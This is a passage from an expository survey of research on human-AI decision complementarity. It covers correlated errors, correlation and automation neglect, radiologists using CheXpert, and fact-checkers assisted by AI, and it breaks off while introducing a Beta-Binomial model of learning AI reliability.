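Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, dropped that assumption. In their model, the person and the classifier each have a hidden score for every possible label of an image. The correct label tends to score higher than the others, but the scores are noisy, and the person's noise can be correlated with the classifier's. The model estimates this correlation, *ρ*, from images with known labels. For two equally good parties, adding the second multiplies the ratio of signal to noise by

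$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}$$

This is 1.41 if the two are independent and 1 (no gain at all) if they are perfectly correlated.

The data came from 145 people, who made 28,997 classifications of distorted photographs into 16 categories and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five neural networks classified the same images. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, and about 0.7 between two people or two networks. By the formula, a second opinion improves the signal by 20% at a correlation of 0.4 and by only 8% at 0.7. A person could therefore gain more from a network than from an equally accurate person.

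Steyvers and colleagues asked when a person paired with a network would beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks, which is a different test from the usual one for complementarity. The mixed pair did so only when the person's accuracy was fairly close to the network's. Confidence ratings helped, and the networks' ratings helped more than the people's.

In that study an algorithm combined the answers, but in most applications a person has to. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which human-AI combinations did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. They achieved complementarity, meaning they outperformed both, in only 30% of cases. The paper also proves that above a critical correlation between human and AI errors, no way of combining their answers achieves complementarity. A poor result in an experiment can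 mean either that the AI had little to add or that people used it badly.

### What a signal is worth

Amin and colleagues separate these two explanations. They begin with the loss, *L*, which is the cost of a decision given the true state *Y*. Someone with no evidence can at best make the one choice with the lowest expected loss, *L*<sub>0</sub>. The *value* of a signal *S* is how much an ideal decision-maker could reduce that loss by using it:

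$$v(S)=L_0-\min_{\delta}\,E\big[L(Y,\delta(S))\big]$$

Here *δ* is a rule that turns the signal into a decision. Value can't be negative, because an ideal decision-maker can always ignore the signal. If *H* is the user's own evidence and *A* the AI's signal, the *marginal value* of the AI is what it adds for someone who already has *H*:

$$v(A\mid H)=v(H,A)-v(H)$$

Amin and colleagues use a disease that affects 0.1% of patients to show how much an AI's value can differ from its marginal value. A physician and an AI each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy, independently. Each flag multiplies the odds of disease by 70. The odds start at 1 to 999, so one flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but two raise it to 83.1%.

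Suppose every wrong decision has a loss of 1, so that treatment makes sense when the probability of disease is above 50%. Of a million patients, 1,000 are sick, and treating nobody gives a loss of 1,000. The physician alone can do no better, because a 6.5% probability of disease is too low to justify treatment. The AI alone can do no better either, so each signal has a value of zero by itself. Both signals are positive for 490 of the sick patients and about 100 of the healthy ones. Treating only those patients leaves 510 sick patients untreated and treats about 100 healthy patients unnecessarily, for a total loss of about 610. The AI's marginal value is therefore about 390.

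If both instead react only to the same laboratory result, they always flag the same patients. The probability that a patient with two flags has the condition is then still 6.5%, but a physician who assumes the flags are independent will put it at 83%.

Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio of an AI answer's marginal value (what it adds to the user's own evidence) to its standalone value can be any number from zero upwards. In one of their constructions, the AI's answer is scrambled with something like a coin toss that only the user can see, so the answer and the coin toss are useful only together. Real AI systems are not like this, but the proof shows that an AI's benchmark score is a poor guide to its value to a particular expert.

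### The gain from assistance

The paper's main theorem says what happens when a real user, with decision rule $\hat\delta$, replaces the ideal one, whose rule is *δ*\*:

$$\text{gain from the AI}=v(A\mid H)-E\big[L(\delta^*(H,A),\hat\delta(H,A))\big]$$

The user's gain from the AI is its marginal value minus a penalty for misusing it. If the penalty is larger than the marginal value, the user would have done better without the AI.

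For any loss function, the gain that people achieve equals, by definition, the gain they could have achieved minus the gain they waste. The theorem adds a formula for the waste that holds for Bregman losses, a family that includes squared error and log loss but not a simple count of right and wrong answers. For these losses, the waste equals the average loss the user's decision would incur if the ideal decision were the true answer. With squared error, this is the average squared distance between the user's estimate and the ideal one.

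The theorem also compares the assisted user with an unassisted user who makes perfect use of their own evidence, which few people do. Someone who uses their own evidence badly may gain more from an AI than the theorem suggests, because they have more room to improve.

### Cues and overlap

To calculate the two terms, Amin and colleagues build both signals from a common pool of cues. The unknown *Y* is now a number, such as a patient's true blood pressure, and the loss is the squared error of the user's estimate. Each cue equals *Y* plus independent, normally distributed noise. The user and the AI each average the cues they have.

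The strength of each source is its *precision*, one divided by the variance of its error. An average of twice as many cues has twice the precision. The user's precision is *τ*<sub>H</sub>, the AI's is *τ*<sub>A</sub>, and the prior has a precision too, *τ*<sub>0</sub>. The *overlap coefficient* is the share of the AI's cues that the user already has:

$$\lambda=\frac{\text{AI's cues that the user already has}}{\text{all the AI's cues}}$$

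If the user and the AI each have 30 cues and share 20 of them, the overlap is two thirds. It is also two thirds if the AI has only 9 cues and the user already has 6 of them.

An ideal user subtracts what they already knew from the AI's signal. The precision of what is left is

$$\tilde\tau=\frac{(1-\lambda)^2}{1/\tau_A-\lambda^2/\tau_H}$$

If the user and the AI each have 30 cues, 20 of them shared, and each has a precision of 1, the AI's answer adds 0.20 to the user's precision. The AI's ten new cues would add 0.33 if the user could see them separately. The user gains less because they see only the AI's average and can't tell which cues went into it. In this model, an AI that reported its new evidence separately would be more useful than one that gave a single overall estimate.

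### When the AI helps, harms or should decide alone

A user who neglects the overlap weights each source by its precision, as if all were independent:

$$\text{estimate}=\frac{\tau_0\mu_0+\tau_H H+\tau_A A}{T},\qquad T=\tau_0+\tau_H+\tau_A$$

where *μ*<sub>0</sub> is the prior mean. If the sources really were independent, the expected squared error would be 1/*T*. However, the shared cues push the user's own evidence and the AI's in the same direction. The covariance of their errors is *λ*/*τ*<sub>H</sub>. With the weights above, it adds 2*τ*<sub>H</sub>*τ*<sub>A</sub> × *λ*/*τ*<sub>H</sub> = 2*λτ*<sub>A</sub> to the numerator of the squared error, and the denominator is *T*²:

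$$\text{loss}=\frac{1}{T}+\frac{2\lambda\tau_A}{T^2}$$

The user believes the loss is just the first term, so they are overconfident as well as less accurate than they could be.

The user alone has a loss of 1/(*τ*<sub>0</sub> + *τ*<sub>H</sub>), and the AI alone 1/(*τ*<sub>0</sub> + *τ*<sub>A</sub>). Some algebra shows that assistance beats the user alone when

$$\tau_A>(2\lambda-1)(\tau_0+\tau_H)$$

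If less than half of the AI's evidence is old news, the right-hand side is negative and any AI helps, however weak. With more overlap than that, a weak AI does harm, because the user double-counts more than they learn. At the other end, the AI alone beats the assisted user when

$$2\lambda\tau_A(\tau_0+\tau_A)>\tau_H\,T$$

Now take a prior precision of 1, a human precision of 1 and an overlap of 0.67. The first condition gives a threshold of 0.34 × 2 = 0.68. The second becomes 1.34*τ*<sub>A</sub>(1 + *τ*<sub>A</sub>) > 2 + *τ*<sub>A</sub>, which holds above about 1.10. Assistance therefore harms below an AI precision of 0.68, beats both alternatives from there to 1.10, and loses to the AI alone above that. The losses at one point in each range bear this out:

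| AI precision | User alone | AI alone | User with AI, neglecting overlap | User with AI, ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | **0.500** | 0.769 | 0.511 | 0.491 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | **0.482** | 0.455 |
| 1.3 | 0.500 | **0.435** | 0.463 | 0.427 |

(Bold marks the lowest loss in each row, leaving out the ideal user.)

The same table gives the theorem's two terms. At a precision of 0.3, the AI's marginal value is 0.009, less than the 0.020 lost to misuse. At 1.0 the figures are 0.045 and 0.027, and at 1.3 they are 0.073 and 0.036. Both grow as the AI improves, but the marginal value grows faster.

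The ideal user does better than the AI alone in every row. In the last row, the only reason to let the AI decide alone is the user's mistake, and correcting that mistake would be slightly better than removing the user.

The middle range shrinks as overlap grows. With these precisions, it disappears at an overlap of 0.75. Beyond that, the best choice switches directly from the user alone to the AI alone where the two are equally good.

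Amin and colleagues conclude that if AI keeps improving and people keep neglecting overlap, the AI alone will inevitably come out ahead. That depends on how much of the user's evidence the AI can access. If its overlap stays at 0.67 as it improves, the AI steadily acquires the user's own cues, and it has about 74% of them by the time its precision reaches the threshold of 1.10. If the pool of sources is fixed and more than about a quarter of what the user knows is out of the AI's reach, as a physician's bedside impressions might be, the AI would run out of cues before reaching that threshold.

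### Yes/no decisions, and the use of distrust

Squared error suits estimates better than yes/no decisions, where a small error in the estimate doesn't matter if it still leads to the right answer. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, the same six researchers adapt the model to decisions scored by accuracy (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). The user adds their own log odds to the AI's and answers yes if the total is positive. If the user and the AI are equally capable, the ideal user multiplies both sets of log odds by 1/(1 + *λ*) before adding them. For example, if the user's evidence and the AI's each give yes a probability of 80%, and half the evidence is shared, the correct combined probability is 86%, while simple addition gives 94%.

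When yes and no are equally common, the thresholds match those from Amin and colleagues' formulas with the prior precision set to zero. A user with a precision of 1 is right 76% of the time. If this user neglects an overlap of 0.67, an AI that is less than 66% accurate harms them, and one that is more than 79% accurate does better alone than the user does with its help. If one answer is more common, the range in which assistance is best can narrow but not widen. The earlier paper's main conclusions therefore don't depend on squared error, though the width of the useful range does depend on the prior.

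Kong and colleagues also let the user discount the AI's log odds by a factor they call trust, which is a weight on evidence, not a belief about how likely the AI is to be right. They argue that a belief about the AI's general ability couldn't play this role, because a calibrated 80% deserves the same weight whether it comes from a strong AI or a weak one. Some discounting helps a user who neglects overlap, because it offsets some of the double-counting. At full weight, a weak AI can do harm once the overlap exceeds 0.5, but at half weight only once it exceeds 0.75. For the 76% user above, halving the weight removes the risk of harm, and the accuracy at which the AI would do better alone falls only from 79% to 78%.

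### Does overlap stay put?

If a better AI simply draws more cues at random from the same pool, its overlap with a given user settles at the share of the pool that the user already has. Amin and colleagues therefore treat overlap as a property of the domain and assume it stays roughly the same as models improve. They acknowledge that overlap could change if AI gained new kinds of input or if people shifted their attention.

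Kong and colleagues estimated overlap from ChatBench, a dataset in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions alone and then again after talking to an AI. Overlap varied by domain, from about 0.20 in mathematics to 0.04 in physics and close to zero in moral reasoning. It also differed between the two AIs, both now old, at 0.071 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.127 for Meta's smaller and weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Random draws from one pool would have given both AIs about the same overlap.

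All of these figures are far below one half, a range in which the theory predicts that even a user who neglects overlap should gain. The workers did gain, going from 61% correct to 82%. GPT-4o alone still outperformed the workers who used it, by 88% to 85%. Kong and colleagues attribute this to workers giving the AI's evidence too little weight, which they estimate at 0.285 of the ideal. They also reject the hypothesis that workers ignored overlap entirely, but there was too little overlap for the data to show how well workers allowed for it.

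The 0.285 needs careful interpretation because the researchers measured the strength of the AI's evidence using information the workers didn't have. They ran the AI up to 50 times on each question and counted the correct answers. On 62% of the observations, the AI was right every time or wrong every time, and the researchers entered these as probabilities of 99.5% and 0.5%. The workers saw only one conversation, so it may be rational for them to give a single confident answer less weight than a record of 50 correct answers out of 50.

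### When the user doesn't know how good the AI is

So far, the user has known the AI's accuracy exactly. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask when a user can be certain of gaining from the AI's forecasts while knowing only that they follow the truth to at least some minimum degree. The user can compare the AI's forecasts with their own as often as they like, since asking an AI takes little effort, but finding out what actually happened is harder.

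If the user knew the AI's quality, any new information would help. Without that knowledge, the user can guarantee a gain if their errors and the AI's are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions. If the errors tend to go the same way, the guarantee needs

$$\text{covariance of the errors}<\text{AI's minimum covariance with the truth}\times\text{share of noise in the user's signal}$$

where the left-hand side is the largest value the user thinks possible. If noise makes up 30% of the variance in the user's signal and the AI's covariance with the truth is at least 0.5, the covariance of the errors must stay below 0.15. An expert with only 10% noise would need it below 0.05. Experts are therefore the hardest people to help safely.

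Byun and Wilder compared human forecasts with forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The human and model errors had a correlation of 0.963 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and 0.216 on the results of 43 social science experiments. Asking the model to reason as a contrarian lowered these to 0.498 and −0.338. No other prompt they tried produced a negative correlation. People and the model may share less evidence than the 0.963 suggests, because two cautious forecasters who answer 50% to every yes/no question make identical errors even if they have read entirely different things. The guarantee is also demanding, and a user content to gain on average could use the AI more freely.

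Combining judgements can reduce accuracy even when each party's confidence is calibrated. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) considers any fixed rule that turns the calibrated probabilities of two or more parties into a yes-or-no answer. Unless the rule essentially always defers to the same party, it will be less accurate than the least accurate party in some situation.

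A small case, built by the method of their proof, shows how. There are 38 questions in three groups:

- 7 where the answer is no,
- 3 where it is yes, which the user can't tell apart from those 7,
- 28 where it is yes, which the AI can't tell apart from those 7.

Suppose there are 38 questions. The user gives yes a probability of 30% on the first ten, and the AI gives it 80% on the 35 that look alike to it. Each is certain, and right, about the rest, and both are perfectly calibrated. On the seven questions where the answer is no, the user gives yes 30% and the AI gives it 80%. The AI is more confident, so following the more confident party gives the wrong answer on all seven. The independence formula gives yes a probability of 63% on these questions, where the true probability is zero. If 38 more questions are added with the roles reversed, the user and the AI each get 66 of the 76 right,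 and following the more confident party gets 62 right.

This went wrong because 80% was correct for the AI's 35 questions as a group but not for the seven on which the user leaned the other way. The one exception is certainty, because a calibrated party that says 100% is always right, whatever anyone else thinks. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest letting one party decide and having the other step in only to correct obvious errors. Without certainty, a guarantee requires either independence or data on how the two parties' predictions relate to each other and to the correct answers. The theorem covers the worst case, so it doesn't imply that following the more confident party usually fails.

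It also does not cover squared error. Peng and colleagues note that averaging two forecasts never gives a larger expected squared error than the worse of the two. In the example with human and AI precisions of 1 and an overlap of 0.67, averaging their separate estimates gives a loss of 0.459, which is close to the ideal 0.455 and lower than the 0.482 the user gets by adding up the evidence as if it were independent. But if the AI's precision is only 0.3, averaging gives 0.548, and the user would do better to ignore the AI.

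The user in Amin and colleagues' model never learns from results, though the results would be informative. With an AI precision of 1.0, this user expects a squared error of 0.333 but gets 0.482. By a rough calculation, about 40 results would be enough to show that something was wrong. The excess error could come from cues the user shares with the AI, or from an AI less precise than advertised. The user could tell which by how often they disagreed with the AI, because shared cues bring the two estimates closer together than the user expects, while an imprecise AI moves them further apart.

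## How people weigh AI predictions: evidence from radiologists

The user in Amin and colleagues' model double-counts shared evidence but otherwise gives the AI's prediction its proper weight. Real people may also give the prediction too much or too little weight. To tell these mistakes apart, an experimenter needs to know what a person thought before seeing the prediction, how much the prediction added, and what the person thought afterwards. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) set out to measure all three with professional radiologists.

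### Two weights

They started from a weighted form of Bayes' rule that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980. On the log odds scale, a Bayesian simply adds the AI's evidence to their own. Grether's version multiplies each by a weight first:

$$\text{reported log odds}=b\times(\text{AI's evidence})+d\times(\text{own log odds})$$

The AI's evidence is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. The person's own log odds are those they would have reported without the AI, and they include the base rate. If the weight on the AI's evidence, *b*, and the weight on the person's own log odds, *d*, are both 1, the person follows Bayes' rule. Agarwal and colleagues call it *automation neglect* when *b* is smaller than *d*, and *automation bias* when *b* is larger. Because the definition compares the two weights, a person can show automation neglect by underweighting the AI's evidence or by overweighting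 their own judgement.

In the yes/no task, suppose again that the user says no (−0.85) and the AI says yes (+1.39). A user with *b* = 0.5 and *d* = 1 ends up at

$$0.5\times1.39-0.85\approx-0.15,\quad\text{a probability of about }46\%$$

This user moves from 30% to 46% and still answers no, whereas a Bayesian would have reached 63% and switched to yes. If both errors are equally bad, a user with any *b* below about 0.61 keeps their original answer in every disagreement. The AI's answer changes their belief but never their decision, so they remain right 70% of the time instead of 80%.

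### The radiology experiment

The 227 radiologists read chest X-rays of 324 past patients of Stanford University's healthcare system. Most of the radiologists worked for teleradiology companies that serve US hospitals, and the rest worked for a hospital group in Vietnam. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier trained on 224,316 X-rays. It gave a probability for each possible finding, based only on the image.

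Every participant saw the X-ray. The researchers independently varied whether participants also saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), which gave four conditions. For each finding, participants moved a slider to show how probable they thought it was and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and the area around it.

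Comparing the same radiologist on the same patient with and without AI is difficult, because people remember cases. The researchers used three designs with different weaknesses:

| Design | Radiologists | Patients each | Same patient with and without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 | No |
| 2 | 33 | 60 | Yes, in all four conditions, at least two weeks apart |
| 3 | 35 | 50 | Yes, always without AI first |

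The second design left two weeks between sessions to let memories fade, which seems to have worked. Radiologists' assessments moved towards an AI prediction they could see, but not towards one they had seen in an earlier session.

Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so five chest specialists at Mount Sinai in New York assessed all 324 patients, using the clinical history but not the AI's predictions. The researchers counted a finding as present if the specialists' average probability was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with that standard.

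### Better than most radiologists, but no help on average

The AI's AUROC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of the AI's predictions and the radiologists' unassisted reports reached 0.88, so using both could improve on the AI alone.

Radiologists who saw the AI's predictions moved their reports about 18% closer to them. But the average gap between their reports and the specialists' standard did not shrink. The gap was 0.226 for radiologists who had only the X-ray, and the AI's predictions increased it by an estimated 0.003 (standard error 0.004). Clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the gap by 0.009, or 4%, a small but statistically significant gain.

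The average combines cases where the AI's prediction helped with cases where it hurt. When the AI put the probability of a finding below 20%, showing the prediction brought radiologists closer to the standard. When it put the probability between about 20% and 60%, radiologists did worse with the prediction than without it. There were too few cases above 80% to tell whether predictions in that range also help.

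The researchers also sorted cases by the radiologist's assessment without the AI. Assistance appeared to help when the radiologist had been unsure and to do harm when they had been confident that nothing was wrong. Part of this pattern would probably appear even without AI, because an extreme first reading tends to be followed by a less extreme second one. Sorting by the AI's prediction avoids this problem because the prediction is the same for both readings.

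A Bayesian who understood the AI could not do worse with it than without it, whatever range its predictions fell in. So these radiologists were making some mistake, and the next step was to identify it.

### Estimating the weights

Sixty-eight radiologists assessed the same patients with and without AI, so two of the three quantities in Grether's formula are easy to obtain. The unassisted reports give the radiologists' own log odds, and the assisted reports give their log odds with AI. The third quantity, the AI's evidence, is harder to obtain because what a prediction of 30% adds depends on what the radiologist has already noticed.

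Agarwal and colleagues estimated the evidence that the AI added using gradient-boosted trees, a machine-learning method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. They trained the trees to predict the specialists' verdict from the AI's predictions and the radiologist's unassisted reports. They then subtracted the radiologist's own log odds from the trees' log odds to isolate the AI's contribution. This works only if the reports capture everything the radiologist and the AI both drew from the image. People also don't give exactly the same answer to the same X-ray twice, so the researchers used other radiologists' readings of each case to correct for that noise.

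They then compared three accounts of how radiologists value an AI prediction. The last column measures each account's misfit, which is lower when the account's errors are less related to information it should already have used.

| The radiologist treats the AI's prediction | Weight on AI (*b*) | Weight on self (*d*) | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| as independent of their own reading | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.25 |
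| as overlapping with their own reading of that finding | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.22 |
| as overlapping, and uses predictions for other findings too | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.27 |

The first account fits far better than the other two, which statistical tests reject in its favour. By this estimate, radiologists show both automation neglect and correlation neglect (the paper calls the latter "signal dependence neglect"). With these weights, the user in the yes/no task would raise their probability only from 30% to 40% after seeing the AI's yes.

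The evidence for correlation neglect is stronger than the evidence for automation neglect. Radiologists reported an average probability of 23% for findings that were present in about 15% of cases, so their reports were not calibrated. When the researchers first converted the unassisted reports into actual frequencies, the account with correlation neglect still fitted best, but its weights became 0.60 on the AI and 0.64 on the radiologist. With these weights, radiologists underweight both sources about equally, which is hardly automation neglect. But even this account fitted the converted data poorly, with a misfit of 93, so it is not clear which pair of weights to believe.

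### Why a small weight cannot do the harm by itself

Suppose a radiologist correctly judges what the AI adds but gives it a quarter of its proper weight. Their belief moves in the right direction, but not far enough. If it still crosses the threshold for treatment, a Bayesian's belief would have crossed it too, so every decision the radiologist changes is one a Bayesian would also have changed. The radiologist will miss some changes they should have made, but assistance can only help. The proof requires *d* to be exactly 1, and Agarwal and colleagues consider their estimate of 0.88 close enough.

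Correlation neglect is different because it can move a belief that should stay put, or move it the wrong way. Suppose a finding has a base rate of 15%. The radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 30%. The AI's prediction, based on the same shadow, is also 30%. It adds no new information, so the radiologist should stay at 30%. But compared with the base rate, a prediction of 30% looks like evidence of disease, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. A radiologist who treats it as independent evidence moves up to 51% at full weight, and to 35% at a weight of 0.26.

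Even the smaller shift in probability can change the decision. The radiologists' recommendations implied that they considered a false alarm about half as bad as a miss, which puts the threshold for follow-up at a probability of about 33%. Without the AI, the radiologist in the example would not have recommended follow-up, but they do so after seeing a prediction that repeats what they already knew.

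The same thing happened in the data. For AI predictions between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their reports on average, whereas a Bayesian would have lowered them. Only the account with correlation neglect predicts the rise. (A radiologist who simply reported the higher of the two probabilities would also go up in this range, but would never come down, and these radiologists did come down when the AI was confident that a finding was absent.)

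A finer test groups cases by the type of error a radiologist with correlation neglect would make. Negative numbers mean assistance brought reports closer to the standard.

| If the radiologist ignores the overlap, they update | Share of cases | Observed effect | Predicted with correlation neglect | Predicted without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in the right direction, but not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.018 | −0.143 |
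| in the right direction, possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | +0.001 | −0.008 |
| in the wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | +0.023 | −0.060 |

The three observed effects, weighted by their shares, add up to about 0.002, which is why there was no apparent effect on average. The model without correlation neglect gets two of the three signs wrong, while the model with it gets all three right. But that model predicts only about a fifth of the improvement in the first row, so it explains the harm much better than the improvement.

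### Who should read the X-ray?

If radiologists used the AI's predictions as Bayesians would, a hospital would let the AI decide the cases where a radiologist's time was not worth paying for, and show radiologists its predictions on all the others. Real radiologists don't use the predictions this way, so the hospital could also have them read some cases without the AI.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated whether it was cheapest to use the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist assisted by the AI at each level of the AI's prediction. They set the cost of a radiologist's time at $10 and the cost of the AI at zero, and varied the cost of a missed diagnosis. For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost all cases if a miss costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should take over more of the uncertain cases, up to 51% of all cases, and read most of them without seeing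 the AI's prediction. Assistance helped radiologists when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, but the AI alone did even better on those cases, and assisted radiologists were no faster than unassisted ones.

This calculation assumes that radiologists would read cases as they did in the experiment. They might read the remaining cases differently if they knew that the AI had already handled the easy ones.

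### Another standard, a newer AI, more practice

The AI's lead over the radiologists depends partly on who defines the right answer. The researchers built an alternative standard from the participants' own unassisted readings with clinical history, excluding those of the radiologist being assessed. By that standard, the AI beat only 43% of participants. Its average effect on radiologists also varies with the standard, from a slight improvement to a clear deterioration. Either group of radiologists can be wrong, even when many of them agree. The finding that the AI helps when it is confident and harms when it is uncertain depends less on which standard is used.

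The choice of measure also matters. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed data from the same radiologists on 15 findings, counting a probability as accurate if it fell on the same side of 50% as the specialists'. Accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it. But most of these findings are rare, and their base rates suggest that answering "absent" every time would score about 94%, so this measure is weak evidence of whether AI made anyone a better radiologist. Martin mainly studied who gains from AI. Radiologists with lower unassisted accuracy gained more. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy also gained more, though this association was not statistically significant in two of the three designs taken separately.

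The estimated weights also come from radiologists using one particular tool, CheXpert, which is old. A better classifier, or one that could read the clinical history, would change both how much information the AI adds and how much its information overlaps with the radiologist's.

Participants also had little time to get used to the AI. They saw performance figures and 50 example X-rays with its predictions, then began. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied years of ordinary work, using 117,063 scans that 389 radiologists at a US health system read for blood clots in the lungs. In the first year after the health system introduced an AI, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, and by the second year they rejected 12%. They may have learned that the flags were usually right or stopped checking as carefully. The software's interface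 also improved during the period.

Agreement between radiologists and an AI is hard to interpret from hospital records, because they contain only the final diagnosis, made with the AI's prediction on the screen. When the AI reported no clot, radiologists agreed 97% of the time, but most of them would presumably have reached the same conclusion alone.

### Inferring reliance without a first answer

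Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, addressed this problem by modelling how each person would have answered alone. Sixty people sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, alternating between blocks with and without AI advice. The model uses the blocks without advice to estimate each person's ability and each image's difficulty, then calculates *θ*, the probability that a given person would have got a given image right unaided.

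The model assumes that people keep their answer if the AI agrees with it. If the AI disagrees, they switch to its answer with probability *α*. When the AI is right, therefore,

$$P(\text{person gives the AI's answer})=\theta+(1-\theta)\,\alpha$$

Suppose someone would get 60% of the images that the AI gets right correct alone, and gives the AI's answer on 80% of them. Then *α* is (0.8 − 0.6)/0.4, or 50%. The 80% agreement makes this person look very reliant, but they switch to the AI's answer in only half of their disagreements. Tejeda and colleagues estimated *α* separately for three levels of the person's confidence, four levels of the AI's confidence and three AIs of different accuracy.

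As a check on the estimates, another 75 people answered before seeing the advice, so that any switch was visible. The inferred rates closely tracked the observed ones. People also relied on the AI quite effectively compared with the best possible policy, which is more encouraging than the radiology result.

The model can overestimate *α* when people and the AI make the same mistakes. It assumes that a person who is wrong is equally likely to pick any of the 15 wrong categories. If *θ* is 60%, the person should pick the AI's wrong answer by chance less than 3% of the time. But if a distorted dog looks like a cat to both, the person might pick the AI's wrong answer on 20% of such images without looking at the advice, and the estimated *α* would be about 18%. Boidot, who applied a similar approach to the same data, argues that the table of *α* values needs refinement to explain some unexpected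 results.

*α* measures reliance, not the weight that people give to the AI's evidence. For example, the user in the yes/no task who gives that evidence a weight of 0.5 has an *α* of zero.

### Predicting accuracy without modelling the user

The designer of a system may not need to know why people use an AI as they do. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) summarises the user in a single curve, *V*(*x*), the probability that a person classifies a case correctly after learning that the AI gives "yes" a calibrated probability of *x*. The AI alone would be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger, and the designer should let it decide wherever that probability exceeds *V*(*x*). Economists call *V* a sufficient statistic because it contains everything the designer needs to know about the user.

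The method assumes that accuracy depends only on *x*, however the AI arrived at it and whatever the designer hides. Suppose the AI gives 50% on half the cases and 90% on the other half, and the display shows only the average, 70%. People must then be exactly as accurate as they would be on cases where the AI gives 70%. If the assumption holds, a designer can measure the curve once, with the AI's probabilities in full view, and calculate how well people would do under any scheme that shows, blurs or withholds them. Biased users can still satisfy the assumption, including those who follow Grether's formula with the wrong weights or make less effort when the AI is confident.

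The researchers tested the method on fact-checking. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model at the time (2024). They could search the web and the AI could not. They were right 73.5% of the time, and the AI alone 73.3%. When the AI was at 50%, people still got 62% right. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to copy it. From this curve the researchers predicted the accuracy of five schemes, which they then tried on 2,000 new people:

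| Scheme | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see a three-level signal | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without it | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

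The ranking came out almost as predicted. As in radiology, dividing the cases between people and AI achieved nearly all of the gain, and showing people the AI's probability on their share added only 0.2 percentage points. However, a joint test rejects the predictions (p = 0.01). One of the two clear misses, in the third row, has no bearing on the assumption, because the scheme was the same as in the first stage and people did worse the second time.

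The other miss, in the first row, arises because people's signals depend on the AI's, which breaks the assumption, as the researchers acknowledge. For example, suppose a person always knows exactly what the AI knows. If the AI is at 50% because it has no idea, the person has no idea either and is right half the time. If the AI is certain about every case but the display shows only the average of 50%, the person is always right, even though the displayed number is the same. In the fact-checking task, the correlation between people's judgements and the AI's was only 0.13 to 0.20 once the correct answer was fixed, but statements that were easy for the AI were also slightly easier for people, so people without the AI did better than the curve predicted.

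The method would be riskier for radiologists and an AI reading the same X-ray, because they share much more information. The risk is greatest for schemes that hide or blur the AI's probability. The scheme in the last row always shows people the AI's full probability on the cases they decide, as the researchers did when they measured the curve.

The curve can also be used to forecast results with better AI, assuming people respond to a given probability as they did in 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with web search, was right on 86.4% of a sample of the statements. The best scheme would still assign 13.9% of the cases to people, but this would raise accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points. If people decided every case and could see Sol's probabilities, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

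### Two routes to automation neglect

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky also fitted Grether's formula to the fact-checkers and found weights of 0.8 on the AI and 1.6 on their own judgment. This is automation neglect again under the definition that compares the two weights, but it comes almost entirely from overconfidence. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers calculated that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the underweighting of the AI would raise it by 0.1. Showing participants how often they are wrong might therefore help them more than telling them how good the AI is.

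They suggest that professionals such as radiologists know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs do the reverse. However, the two sets of weights are not directly comparable. The fact-checking study calibrates a person's own evidence before entering it into the formula, so an overconfident person gets a weight above 1. The main radiology estimate instead uses the radiologist's own unassisted report, so an overconfident radiologist who gave the same report twice would get a weight of exactly 1. The calibrated version of the radiology estimate allows a fairer comparison. In that version, radiologists gave a weight of 0.60 to the AI and 0.64 to themselves. They do look less overconfident than the fact-checkers on those figures, but there is little sign that they distrusted the AI more than their own reading.

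## Learning how reliable an AI is from its results

So far, the user in the yes/no task has known that the AI is right 80% of the time, but most users don't know how accurate their AI is. A user who finds out after each case whether the AI was right can estimate its accuracy by counting how often it was right. The simplest models assume that the user always learns the correct answer and that the AI doesn't state its confidence.

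### Counting successes and errors

The Beta-Binomial model treats the AI's true accuracy, *q*, as an unknown number between 0 and 1. The user starts with a Beta distribution, which spreads belief over the possible values of *q* in proportion to

$$q^{\,a-1}(1-q)^{\,b-1}$$

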